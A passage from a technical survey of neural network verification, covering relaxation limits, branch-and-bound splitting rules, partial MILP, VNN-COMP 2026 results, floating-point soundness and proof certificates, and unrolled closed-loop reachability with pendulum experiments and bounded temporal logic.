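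| Network | Radius | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | 2026 method | 2026 method with case splitting | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 3 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 0 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 5 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 32/255 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |

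Most of the gap between α-CROWN and the attack limit on these networks was therefore due to the relaxation. The 2026 method was slower, however, taking 25 seconds per image on the last network without case splitting, compared with 8 seconds for SDP-CROWN.

### Limits and ways around them

As the previous section explained, no convex relaxation that covers one layer at a time, or only a fixed fraction of the layers together, is exact for every network. Mao and colleagues extend the result from the first case to the second by padding the network. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so another ReLU layer can copy them unchanged. With enough copying layers between the two halves of a network, no group of jointly relaxed layers includes both halves. The padded network computes the same function, but the relaxation is still inexact. Rescaling the output weights can then make the error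 arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues formalised their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

They also prove that rewriting the network can restore exactness. Let p and q be the true minimum and maximum of the output y over the input region. Adding two layers that compute

q − ReLU(q − p − ReLU(y − p))

leaves every real output unchanged and forces every relaxed output to lie between p and q. The construction needs p and q in advance, so it cannot help to find them, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge.

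They say no single-neuron relaxation can achieve this, citing Baader and colleagues' theorem about max(x, y). But that theorem concerns networks that must be exact on every input box. For one fixed region, even interval arithmetic is exact on the rewritten network, because both ReLUs output at least 0 and the outer one outputs at most q − p.

For a network with a single hidden layer, a joint relaxation of the whole layer is exact on every box, because the output is a linear function of the hidden neurons. It can therefore bound max(x, y) exactly, which the triangle relaxation cannot. Baader and colleagues also show that single-layer joint relaxations can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one input, whereas the triangle relaxation is guaranteed to be exact only for the convex ones.

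For deeper networks, the practical way around the limit is to split the problem into cases until the relaxation of each case is tight enough.

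## Splitting into cases to reach an exact answer

Branch and bound splits a verification problem into cases, bounds each case with a relaxation, and splits any case that the bound leaves undecided again. Fixing a neuron as active or inactive replaces its triangle with an exact line, so each split removes one source of looseness.

The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original problem. It then repeats four steps:

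1. Take a case from the list and bound it with the relaxation.
2. If the bound proves the property, close the case.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on the input where the relaxation reaches its bound. If the real output violates the property, stop, because the property is false.
4. If it does not, choose an unstable neuron and put two new cases on the list, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.

When the list is empty, the property holds, because the closed cases together cover the whole input region.

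### The tree for the two-neuron network

Suppose the property is y ≤ 2.5. The triangles alone give y ≤ 3, so the verifier has to split.

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | x₁ + 2 | 3 | Split neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | Close |
| Neuron 1 active | (3x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 | 3 | Split neuron 2 |
| Both active | 2x₁ | 2 | Close |
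| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | Close |

The first split alone left the overall bound, which is the largest bound among the cases, at 3. With neuron 1 active, the LP's solution moves to x = (1, 1). Neuron 1 is now exact, but the relaxation still allows neuron 2 to output 1 when its true output is 0. Splitting on neuron 2 first would have been no better, because the two neurons have symmetric roles.

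The search solved five LPs here, one more than trying all four patterns would have taken, but it saves work on larger networks. If 30 other neurons are unstable when the verifier closes a case, it avoids checking up to 2³⁰ patterns, about a billion.

### Why the search ends, and how long it can take

Each split fixes one neuron, so if a network has n unstable neurons, no case is more than n splits deep. At that depth no triangles remain and the LP is exact, so its solution either proves the property for that case or is a real counterexample. Branch and bound on neurons is therefore complete, as long as the verifier solves these last LPs exactly.

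The tree can still grow exponentially. Take k copies of the two-neuron network, each with its own two inputs, and add up their outputs. The true maximum is 2k. To prove that the sum never exceeds 2k + 0.5, the verifier has to bring every copy's bound down to 2, which takes three closed cases per copy. The tree needs a separate case for every combination, so it has at least 3ᵏ closed cases. That is 59,049 for ten copies (20 neurons) and about 7 × 10²³ for fifty copies (100 neurons). Bounding each copy separately would take only three cases per copy.

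### Cutting the input region instead

A verifier can also divide the input box. Smaller boxes narrow the bounds on every neuron, which shrinks all the triangles. In the two-neuron network, cutting the box at x₂ = 0 lowers the overall bound from 3 to 2.67, and then cutting both halves at x₁ = 0 lowers it to 2.5, which proves the property.

These cuts never prove the stronger property y ≤ 2, although it is true. In a square of side h at the corner (1, 1), the second neuron is still unstable, and the bound is 2 + h/2, which approaches 2 as the squares shrink but never reaches it. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) shows the same failure on a network that computes max(x, y).

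They cut where a neuron changes state, which in this example is along the slanted line x = y. One cut then settles the problem. On the ACAS Xu networks, their tool needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, which halves one input range at a time, in 93.5% of cases. In one case it closed 64 subproblems, compared with ReluVal's 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.6% of cases, because it must solve LPs for every slanted cut to find the limits of the new regions. It is also not guaranteed to finish.

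Splitting the input region is impractical when there are many inputs. For example, halving the range of each pixel in a 784-pixel image gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Verifiers therefore usually split the input region for controllers with few inputs and split neurons for image classifiers.

### Split constraints in bound propagation

Splitting a neuron makes its ReLU linear, but it also adds a constraint, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, that an ordinary backward pass ignores. This can make a bound worse. Before any split, propagation with both slopes at 0 gives y ≥ 0 for the two-neuron network. If we fix neuron 1 as active and replace a₁ with z₁, the same calculation gives

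y ≥ z₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≥ −2

The bound is looser because the calculation still includes inputs with z₁ < 0, which do not belong to this case.

β-CROWN restores the constraint with a multiplier β ≥ 0, much as the previous section's γ brought in joint constraints. Since z₁ ≥ 0, subtracting βz₁ can only lower the right-hand side, so

y ≥ z₁ − βz₁ = (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂)

is valid for every β ≥ 0. Setting β = 1 gives y ≥ 0 again, which is the true minimum. For an inactive neuron the verifier adds βz instead, and for upper bounds both signs reverse. In the language of duality, β is the weight of the split constraint.

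The extra term only changes the coefficient of z when the backward pass reaches that neuron, so it adds almost no computation. Gradient steps adjust the β's together with the slopes α, hence the name α,β-CROWN. If the splits in a case contradict one another, no input satisfies them all. Increasing the β's can then tighten the bound without limit, which closes the case.

This method suits GPUs because all the cases share the same weight matrices and differ only in which neurons are fixed and in the values of α and β. A GPU can therefore bound a large batch of cases with the same matrix multiplications. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with batches of 1,024 on small digit classifiers. LP solvers mostly run on CPUs, and Li, Song and Li (2026) point out in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* that calling a solver for each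 of thousands of cases would leave the GPU idle.

### Choosing the next neuron

The order of splits can greatly change the size of the tree. *Learning to Split* (2025), which trains a splitting rule by reinforcement learning, gives a small example in which splitting on one neuron closes a branch immediately, while splitting on another closes none. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* that some finite partition of the input region removes the LP's error, but that finding the best partition into just two parts is NP-hard. Verifiers therefore use rules of thumb to choose splits.

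BaBSR, a widely used rule, estimates each neuron's effect from numbers the backward pass has already computed. Apart from a correction for the bias, the neuron's score is |c|g if the pass uses its upper line and 0 otherwise. Here c is the neuron's coefficient and g is the height of its triangle at z = 0, as in the error formula from the section on looseness.

Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses such scores to shortlist candidates, then computes bounds for both cases of each one before choosing. It is the default in α,β-CROWN, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026). *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats FSB as an instance of a general approach in which the verifier tests splits before choosing one.

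Li and colleagues instead measure the error at the input x* where the current bound is worst. The last step of the backward pass already identifies x*. They score each neuron by |c| times the distance between its upper line and its true output at x*. They ignore errors in the lower line, since optimising α can reduce those without a split.

In their example, two neurons have equal coefficients and pre-activation ranges of −2 to 18 and −4 to 4. A rule based on width would split the first. At x*, where the pre-activations are 8 and 0, the first neuron's error is 1 and the second's is 2, so their rule splits the second. (The BaBSR gap also favours the second neuron, though only by 2 to 1.8.)

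They tested the rule inside α,β-CROWN. The table shows the average number of splits and, in brackets, the average time in seconds.

| Networks | BaBSR | Li and colleagues' rule | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (9.8) | 8 (7.1) | 6 (10.3) |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (25.2) | 52,884 (30.9) | 19,768 (19.6) |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (40.7) | 48,757 (29.4) | 34,936 (26.1) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 911 (8.5) | 996 (9.6) | 651 (8.4) |

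The new rule beat BaBSR on two of the four networks. FSB needed the fewest splits on all four and was the fastest on three, so trying out splits was usually worth the extra computation. A few hard problems dominate these averages. On the wide network, every rule had a median of three to five splits, and the new rule needed no more splits than BaBSR on 83% of the problems, even though its average was worse.

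A verifier can also change the order in which it visits the open cases. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) first visits the cases most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by their depth in the tree and how badly their bounds violate the property. On 690 problems, the paper's tool, Oliva, was up to 25 times faster than existing methods on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. It helped most when the property was false. If the property is true, the verifier has to close every case anyway, so the order matters much less.

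### Keeping a few binary variables

On some networks, no splitting rule keeps the tree small enough. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 ReLUs. Raising the time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds per image reduced the share of undecided images only from 55% to 50%. A much larger network, with 107,496 ReLUs, had no undecided images after an average of two seconds because its training had made it easy to verify, but that training also left it with an accuracy of 29%.

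For the hard networks, partial MILP keeps the exact 0-or-1 variable for a few selected neurons and relaxes the rest. With K binary variables, the solver has at most 2ᴷ combinations to check, however many neurons the network has. The method goes through the layers in order, solving small MILPs to bound each neuron using the bounds already found for earlier layers.

The k copies of the two-neuron network show why this can require less computation than a single large search. If the copies' outputs are neurons in a second layer, partial MILP can bound each one separately with two binary variables. That takes at most four LPs per copy and gives each output's exact maximum of 2. Adding these bounds gives 2k without examining any of the 3ᵏ combinations.

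The results depend on selecting the right neurons. Liao and colleagues first solve the fully relaxed LP for the neuron they want to bound. For each neuron in the layer just before it, they multiply the connecting weight by a − max(0, z), the error in the LP's solution. For neurons one layer further back, they trace how correcting the error would change the layers in between.

They prove that this score is at least the improvement from making that neuron alone binary, so the method can safely skip a neuron with a score of 0. But the score can overestimate the improvement. At the LP solution x = (1, 0) in the two-neuron network, both neurons score 0.5, yet making only one of them binary leaves the bound at 3, while making both binary lowers it to 2.

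On a convolutional network with 16,634 ReLUs, ten neurons chosen this way tightened one layer's bounds as much as 22 chosen by a version of the FSB score. Four chosen this way tightened them as much as 24 chosen by an older rule based on weights and ranges.

Their complete tool, Hybrid MILP, runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds and then applies partial MILP to the images that are still undecided. The table shows the percentage of images left undecided, with the average time per image in brackets. "Refined β-CROWN" computes the bounds of early neurons with full MILPs before splitting.

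| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 50 (1,026 s) | 13 (92 s) | 13 (46 s) |
| MNIST, 5 × 200 | 46 (930 s) | 9 (80 s) | 8 (71 s) |
| MNIST, 8 × 100 | 58 (1,163 s) | 21 (102 s) | 15 (61 s) |
| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 54 (1,083 s) | 16 (83 s) | 8 (78 s) |
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 50 (1,002 s) | no figure | 10 (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 20 (373 s) | no figure | 11 (417 s) |

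Hybrid MILP left far fewer images undecided than pure branch and bound on all five digit classifiers, and it took less time. On the convolutional network, it roughly halved the undecided share but took slightly more time. Refined β-CROWN did nearly as well on the small digit classifiers, so most of the gain there came from computing accurate bounds for early neurons. Hybrid MILP adds nothing on easy networks, because α,β-CROWN finishes before partial MILP starts.

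### What complete verifiers can solve now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives the most recent broad comparison, with 13 tools and 24 regular and six extended sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 regular and nine extended sets.

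α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. These comprised 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it combines bound propagation, MILPs and branch and bound on a GPU. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 79% and 78%.

The organisers also entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of three tools solved.

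| Networks | Parameters | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 180 | 84 | 84 | 82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80 | 79 | 16 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88 | 89 | 18 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 100 | 89 | 0 |

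The benefit of splitting is clearest on ACAS Xu, where SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true properties and the leading tools proved all 139 within 116 seconds each. The original runs had taken from seconds to days, and some never finished. SuperSimple's low scores on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet exaggerate the difference, because the people who proposed those sets had removed the images that CROWN alone could verify.

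The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel. It solved only 63% of a new set of problems on networks trained with certified training, but the set's proposer had deliberately included problems that α,β-CROWN could not settle in 1,000 seconds.

The overall share of 94% therefore applies to these particular problems. Participants propose many of the sets, vote on which ones count, and can tune their tools to each set. Liao and colleagues argue that the competition has favoured problems that take only tens of seconds.

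### Rounding errors and proof certificates

A complete algorithm can still give a wrong answer if its arithmetic is inexact. MILP solvers accept values slightly off 0 or 1 for binary variables, and bound propagation usually runs in 32- or 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. In the 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. If rounding makes an upper bound slightly too small, the verifier can rule out a case that contains a counterexample. Rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down prevents this, but makes verification somewhat slower and the bounds somewhat looser. PyRAT offers protection against floating-point errors when it runs on a CPU.

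The deployed network rounds too, so a proof that assumes exact real arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs. Two machines can give different results for a borderline input if they add the same terms in a different order.

Competitions before 2026 allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints by a small tolerance. One tool could then correctly prove a property while another received credit for a "counterexample" that existed only within the tolerance. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraint by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported it still earns full points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

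Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate had 955, partly because of a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples, so programming errors can matter as much as rounding.

A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. In a competition that included 200 problems about vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT received full marks because no other tool found a counterexample. But the set's proposers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. The competition results therefore don't establish whether all 200 proofs are correct.

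A proof certificate would let a separate program check such a claim. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes certificates that copy the verifier's search tree. Every closed case comes with a list of weights, called a Farkas vector, for combining its linear constraints into a contradiction. For the case "neuron 1 inactive" in the two-neuron example, the checker adds

a₁ = 0

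a₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1

½x₁ ≤ ½ and −½x₂ ≤ ½

and obtains a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, which contradicts the assumption that y ≥ 2.5. The triangle in the second line depends on the bounds −2 and 2, so the certificate has to prove these as well. The checker also confirms that the cases cover every possibility. It needs only addition and multiplication, which it can carry out exactly with fractions, so it does not have to trust the solver that found the weights.

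A certificate can be as large as the search tree, and it has to justify every shortcut that the verifier took. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) found in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that existing proof-producing verifiers could not justify replacing a network with a simpler one. They propose a certificate that combines a proof that the simpler network has the property with a proof that the simpler network's behaviour includes everything the original can do. The competition does not yet require certificates for proved properties, but its organisers have made this a long-term goal.

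## Copying the network for each time step

A controller runs repeatedly, and each output changes the state it reads next. To check n consecutive runs, a verifier can write out the network's constraints n times, with the constraints of its environment between the copies. The result is a larger program of the same kind.

### The closed loop

A closed loop consists of a network N, an environment P and a region X₀ of possible starting states. As in the first section, each step produces a control input uₜ and then the next state xₜ:

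uₜ = N(xₜ₋₁) and xₜ = P(xₜ₋₁, uₜ)

The sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … is a trajectory. The network has no memory and the environment has no randomness, so the starting state determines the whole trajectory. The n-step reachability question is whether some trajectory starting in X₀ is in a target region after exactly n steps. The target usually contains states to avoid, so the desired answer is usually "no".

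Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) formulated this question as a MILP in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. The idea grew out of Maganti's student project, *Verification of Feed forward ReLU Neural Networks*, which had already extended verification from single networks to properties over time. The method requires the environment to be what Akintunde and colleagues call "linearly definable", meaning that it can be written with linear constraints and whole-number variables, as a ReLU can.

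One of their examples is a 1 kg cart on a frictionless track of length 10. A controller applies a force u between −1 and 1 newton for one second, which changes the position p and velocity v to

p′ = p + v + u/2 and v′ = v + u

unless p′ would fall beyond an end of the track, in which case the cart stops there with velocity 0. Each of the three cases is linear. Three binary variables, exactly one of which equals 1, can select the case that applies.

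Their main example, a pendulum from the OpenAI Gym collection of simulated tasks, does not fit so easily. Its state is the angle θ from the vertical, in radians, and the angular velocity ω. With the constants they give, one step of a twentieth of a second is

ω′ = ω + 0.75 sin θ + 0.15u and θ′ = θ + 0.05ω′

where the torque u is first clipped to the range −2 to 2. Clipping is piecewise linear, but the sine is not. They therefore trained small ReLU networks to imitate the sine and cosine and used those in the environment instead.

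The environment can also have several possible next states. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) studies a walker on ice who may slip to either side of the direction the network chose. If the number of outcomes is limited, a few more binary variables per step can represent which one occurs.

### Sequences the network does not influence

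Some networks process a sequence without affecting it. For example, a video classifier may read all the frames of a clip as one large input. This is an open-loop problem, and it needs only one copy of the network, however many frames there are.

The sequence still matters when defining the input region. A sticker on a road sign changes many frames in the same way, but a box around the clip lets every pixel of every frame vary independently. In *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026) add equations that force chosen pixels in different frames to change by the same amount. Suppose a first-layer neuron computes the difference between one pixel's values in two successive frames, and each value may change by up to ε. The difference can shift by up to 2ε if the values change independently, but not at all if they must change equally.

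Varghese and colleagues compute the first layer's bounds exactly under these equations and use methods that need less computation for the later layers. They prove up to 1.7 times as many classifications robust as existing methods do. The proofs cover only changes that obey the equations, so they don't apply to an attacker who can alter each frame separately.

### The n-step program

For a closed loop, the program contains

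- the inequalities that define X₀, applied to x₀;
- for each step t, a copy of the network's constraints with input xₜ₋₁ and output uₜ;
- for each step t, a copy of the environment's constraints, which relate xₜ₋₁ and uₜ to xₜ;
- the inequalities that define the target, applied to xₙ.

Akintunde and colleagues rename the variables in each copy so that the environment's next state in one copy has the same name as the network's input in the following copy. This joins the copies without extra equations. Writing the copies this way is called unrolling. Every copy has the same weights and biases but its own binary variables, since a neuron may be active at one step and inactive at the next.

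A loop with one state variable and two neurons shows the pattern. Let x₀ lie between −1 and 1, and let

N(x) = 1 − ReLU(2x + 1) + ReLU(2x − 1) and P(x, u) = x + u

The controller pushes the state back towards zero with a force of −2x, limited to the range −1 to 1. Two steps give

a₁ = ReLU(2x₀ + 1), b₁ = ReLU(2x₀ − 1), x₁ = x₀ + 1 − a₁ + b₁

a₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + 1), b₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 1), x₂ = x₁ + 1 − a₂ + b₂

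The MILP encodes each ReLU with the usual four inequalities and a binary variable, so it has four binary variables in total. The controller always overshoots a little. After one step the state lies between −½ and ½, and each later step only changes its sign. The largest possible x₂ is therefore ½.

Each copy also needs valid neuron bounds. The first pre-activation, 2x + 1, ranges from −1 to 3 in the first copy but only from 0 to 2 in the second. Reusing the first copy's wider bounds is safe here because the state never leaves the starting region. If the state did leave that region, those bounds could be too narrow for later copies, and the method would no longer be sound. The starting region must also be bounded. Otherwise, as Sälzer and Lange point out, suitable constants may not exist.

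### Why the encoding is exact

Akintunde and colleagues prove that the program has a solution if and only if some starting state leads to the target in n steps. (They call it a linear program, as Lomuscio and Maganti did, but it has binaries.)

Any real trajectory gives a solution, with each neuron variable set to the neuron's value at that step and each binary set to match. Conversely, every solution is a real trajectory. Its x₀ lies in X₀. Because the encoding of each ReLU is exact, the first copy of the network allows only u₁ = N(x₀), and the first copy of the environment then allows only x₁ = P(x₀, u₁). The same argument fixes x₂ and so on up to xₙ, which satisfies the target's inequalities. A solver that finds a solution therefore returns a full step-by-step record of the failure.

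With one more copy of the network at the end, without an environment, the program can be used to find which control inputs are possible after n steps. Replacing the target with an objective gives the largest or smallest value of a state variable after n steps. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) uses this to bound the reachable set, which is all the states the loop can be in at that step.

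### Complexity

Reachability is already NP-hard for a single step, because the environment can copy the network's output into the state. It stays in NP as steps are added. Akintunde and colleagues state that n-step reachability is NP-complete, but their proof uses the starting state as the certificate, so it has the same gap that Sälzer and Lange found in the proof for single networks. The same repair closes it, which is to have the certificate list the value of every binary variable in every copy of the network. Fixing those values leaves one LP, which takes polynomial time to check.

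This argument counts the horizon n itself, rather than its number of digits, as part of the problem's size. A horizon of 1,000,000 has seven digits but requires a million copies of the network, so the certificate would be far too long if only the digits counted. Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016), in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*, use the same convention for piecewise linear maps in general, and say they do not know the complexity when n is written in digits.

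They also show that deciding whether the system can reach a region within a given number of steps is NP-complete, even with two state variables and a continuous map. The proof encodes the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. One state variable stores the position in the list and the running total. The digits of the other record which numbers to include, and each step reads one digit and updates the total. The map needs more linear pieces as the list gets longer, so the difficulty comes from the number of pieces and steps rather than the size of the state.

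### One linear program for the whole horizon

If every binary variable, including those in the environment, can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a single LP that covers all n steps. As with a single network, infeasibility proves that no trajectory reaches the target after n steps. If the LP has a solution, the question stays open unless running the real loop from that solution's starting state produces a failure.

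In the one-variable loop, the LP for the first step gives x₁ a range of −¾ to ¾. When the second copy's neuron bounds are recomputed from that range, the LP for both steps gives a maximum x₂ of 7/12, or about 0.58, which proves that the loop never reaches x₂ ≥ 0.6. Reusing the first copy's bounds would give a maximum of 0.75, which would leave open whether the loop can reach x₂ ≥ 0.6.

The LP cannot rule out x₂ ≥ 0.55, although the real loop never gets there. One LP solution starts at x₀ = ½, moves correctly to x₁ = −½, and then sets b₂ to 1/12 instead of its true value, 0. The real loop returns to x₂ = ½, so this solution is a false alarm. Restoring the four binary variables rules out x₂ ≥ 0.55.

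A verifier can also relax only some of the neurons. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) represents reachable sets exactly, but the size of the representation grows in proportion to the total number of unstable ReLUs over the horizon. Replacing all of them with triangles tends to make the sets too loose, so the method uses the triangles' areas to help choose which neurons to relax.

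If the environment is itself a ReLU network, the unrolled loop is one deep ReLU network, a fact that Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) use. Layers can pass a state along unchanged because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Bound propagation and branch and bound then apply without modification. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses this approach for more general environments, on the grounds that MILP encodings of closed loops do not scale to large networks.

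### The pendulum experiments

Akintunde and colleagues built their method into a tool called NSVerify, which passes the constraints to Gurobi. They tested a network trained to hold the pendulum upright, using a desktop computer. A single step took 1,214 constraints and 246 binary variables, and Gurobi solved it in about 50 milliseconds.

The first test was for a one-step fault: whether a pendulum that leans left and is already falling left at between 0.10 and 0.18 radians per second can be falling at 0.20 or more one step later. NSVerify found that it can. From θ = −0.049 and ω = −0.165, the controller applies a tiny torque of −0.018 in the wrong direction, and the velocity reaches −0.200. The mirror-image query, with the pendulum falling to the right, had no solution. Akintunde and colleagues conclude that the controller responds differently on the two sides, perhaps because of biased training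 data, and suggest using such faults to produce more training examples.

The stated starting angles run from −π/8 to −π/16, or about −0.39 to −0.20, which excludes −0.049. That value matches −π/64, and π/64 is the limit used in the next experiment, so the printed range may be a mistake. Either way, the controller's failure to resist the fall at that state is a fault. The comparison between left and right is less certain because it depends on both queries having used mirrored ranges.

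The second set of tests covered one to eight steps. The pendulum starts between the vertical and π/64 (2.8 degrees) to the right, with a rightward velocity between 0 and 0.3, and the query is whether its angle can still be at least a small ε after n steps. The table gives the range of solving times over four values of ε, from π/70 down to π/500.

| Steps | Simulated time (s) | Constraints, about | Binaries, about | Solving time (s) |
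|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1,214 | 246 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2,428 | 492 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 4,856 | 984 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 7,284 | 1,476 | 17 to 20 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 9,712 | 1,968 | 77 to 150 |

Increasing the number of steps from one to eight makes the program eight times as large and the solving time more than a thousand times as long. Eight steps cover only 0.4 seconds of the pendulum's motion. A controller that acts more often needs more copies to cover the same time, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that current techniques fail at some point as the control frequency rises. Short horizons are still useful for finding faults, which often appear within a few steps of the start, according to Akintunde and colleagues' 2021 article.

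With enough steps, the query had no solution, and smaller values of ε needed more steps. This shows that the controller pushes the pendulum back from the right, but not that the pendulum is upright, because a pendulum that has swung far to the left also has an angle below ε. Ruling that out requires a second query, for angles of −ε or less. Each answer applies only to step n, so the angle could exceed ε again one step later.

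The slow growth of the horizon was not unique to NSVerify. On 81 true properties of single networks, with a two-hour limit for each property, NSVerify proved 63%, and four other tools of the time proved between 30% and 69%.

In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) split a two-dimensional region of states into the pieces on which the network is linear, and reuse this information from one step to the next instead of solving every step from scratch. On a pendulum and two other control tasks, they verified significantly more steps than Reluplex in the same time, and found a counterexample for one of the controllers.

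Unrolling several steps together can prove safety for enough additional states to justify the extra computation. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), a braking controller takes camera images of the road as input. For a convolutional version that acts ten times a second, analysing one step at a time guaranteed safety for 390 states, compared with 5,739 when three unrolled steps were analysed together. The computation for a controller running at that rate rose from about 125 GPU-hours to 374.

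### The learned environment

The n-step program is exact for the environment it contains, but in the pendulum tests that environment includes trained approximations of sine and cosine. Akintunde and colleagues allow any measure of the approximation error and suggest the average difference over a representative sample. That average can be 0.001 even when the error is 0.1 on one sample in a hundred, and it does not limit the error between samples. They also cite the theorem that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but the theorem guarantees only that a good enough network exists, so the trained one may not be accurate enough.

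The published trajectories allow a rough check. Putting the fault's starting state and torque into the pendulum's equations gives a new velocity of −0.204, while NSVerify reported −0.200. A two-step trajectory in the same article differs from the equations' results by 0.004 and 0.005. Rounding in the printed numbers can explain at most about 0.002 of each difference, so most of it probably comes from the trained approximation of sine.

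The fault remains after this correction, since −0.204 is still beyond the limit of −0.20. A replay like this cannot check a proof that there is no fault. If an error of 0.004 to 0.005 recurred at every step and nothing counteracted it, the angle would be off by 0.007 to 0.009 after eight steps, which is more than the smallest target, π/500 or about 0.006. The actual effect could be smaller, because the controller reacts to the angle, or larger, because gravity amplifies any lean. In all three cases the model places the pendulum too far to the right, which is more likely to invalidate proofs about leaning left than proofs about leaning right. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation matters more as the number of steps grows and that longer horizons need finer models.

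Some verification problems still use a learned model of the environment. One set of problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* approximates a quadrotor drone's motion with a small trained ReLU network, so that ReLUs are the only non-linear functions in the problem. The braking study uses a trained image generator in place of the real camera. In both cases, the proofs apply to the trained model.

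Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, name the work of Akintunde and colleagues among the methods with this weakness. They argue that if a model only approximates the dynamics, finding no counterexamples in it does not justify a sound claim about the original system. They instead enclose the true dynamics between piecewise linear bounds with guaranteed error.

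## Turning a temporal formula into constraints

The n-step program determines whether some trajectory is in a target region after exactly n steps. But a requirement such as "the pendulum never falls" or "the vehicle eventually reaches its goal" covers many steps. Temporal logic expresses such requirements exactly, and a verifier can turn any formula with a time bound into linear constraints and binary variables.

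### Four operators

The simplest formulas, called atoms, are linear inequalities on the state, such as θ ≤ 0.1. At each step of a trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, …, an atom is either true or false. Larger formulas combine atoms using "and", "or", "not" and four operators that refer to later steps. This is the version of linear temporal logic that *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) applies to neural controllers. In the table, φₜ means φ holds at step t, and the bounded forms extend k steps ahead.

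| Formula | Meaning at step 0 | Bounded form |
|---|---|---|
| next φ | φ holds one step later | φ₁ |
| always φ | φ holds now and at every later step | φ₀ and φ₁ and … and φₖ |
| eventually φ | φ holds now or at some later step | φ₀ or φ₁ or … or φₖ |
| ψ until φ | φ holds at some step, and ψ holds at every step before it | φ₀ or (ψ₀ and φ₁) or (ψ₀ and ψ₁ and φ₂) or …, ending with φₖ |

The bounded forms contain only "and" and "or" over numbered steps, so their truth depends only on the states x₀ to xₖ. (Readers who consult Hosseini and colleagues should know that one of their two formulas for bounded "until" has φ and ψ swapped, and that their bounded "always" and "eventually" start at step 1.)

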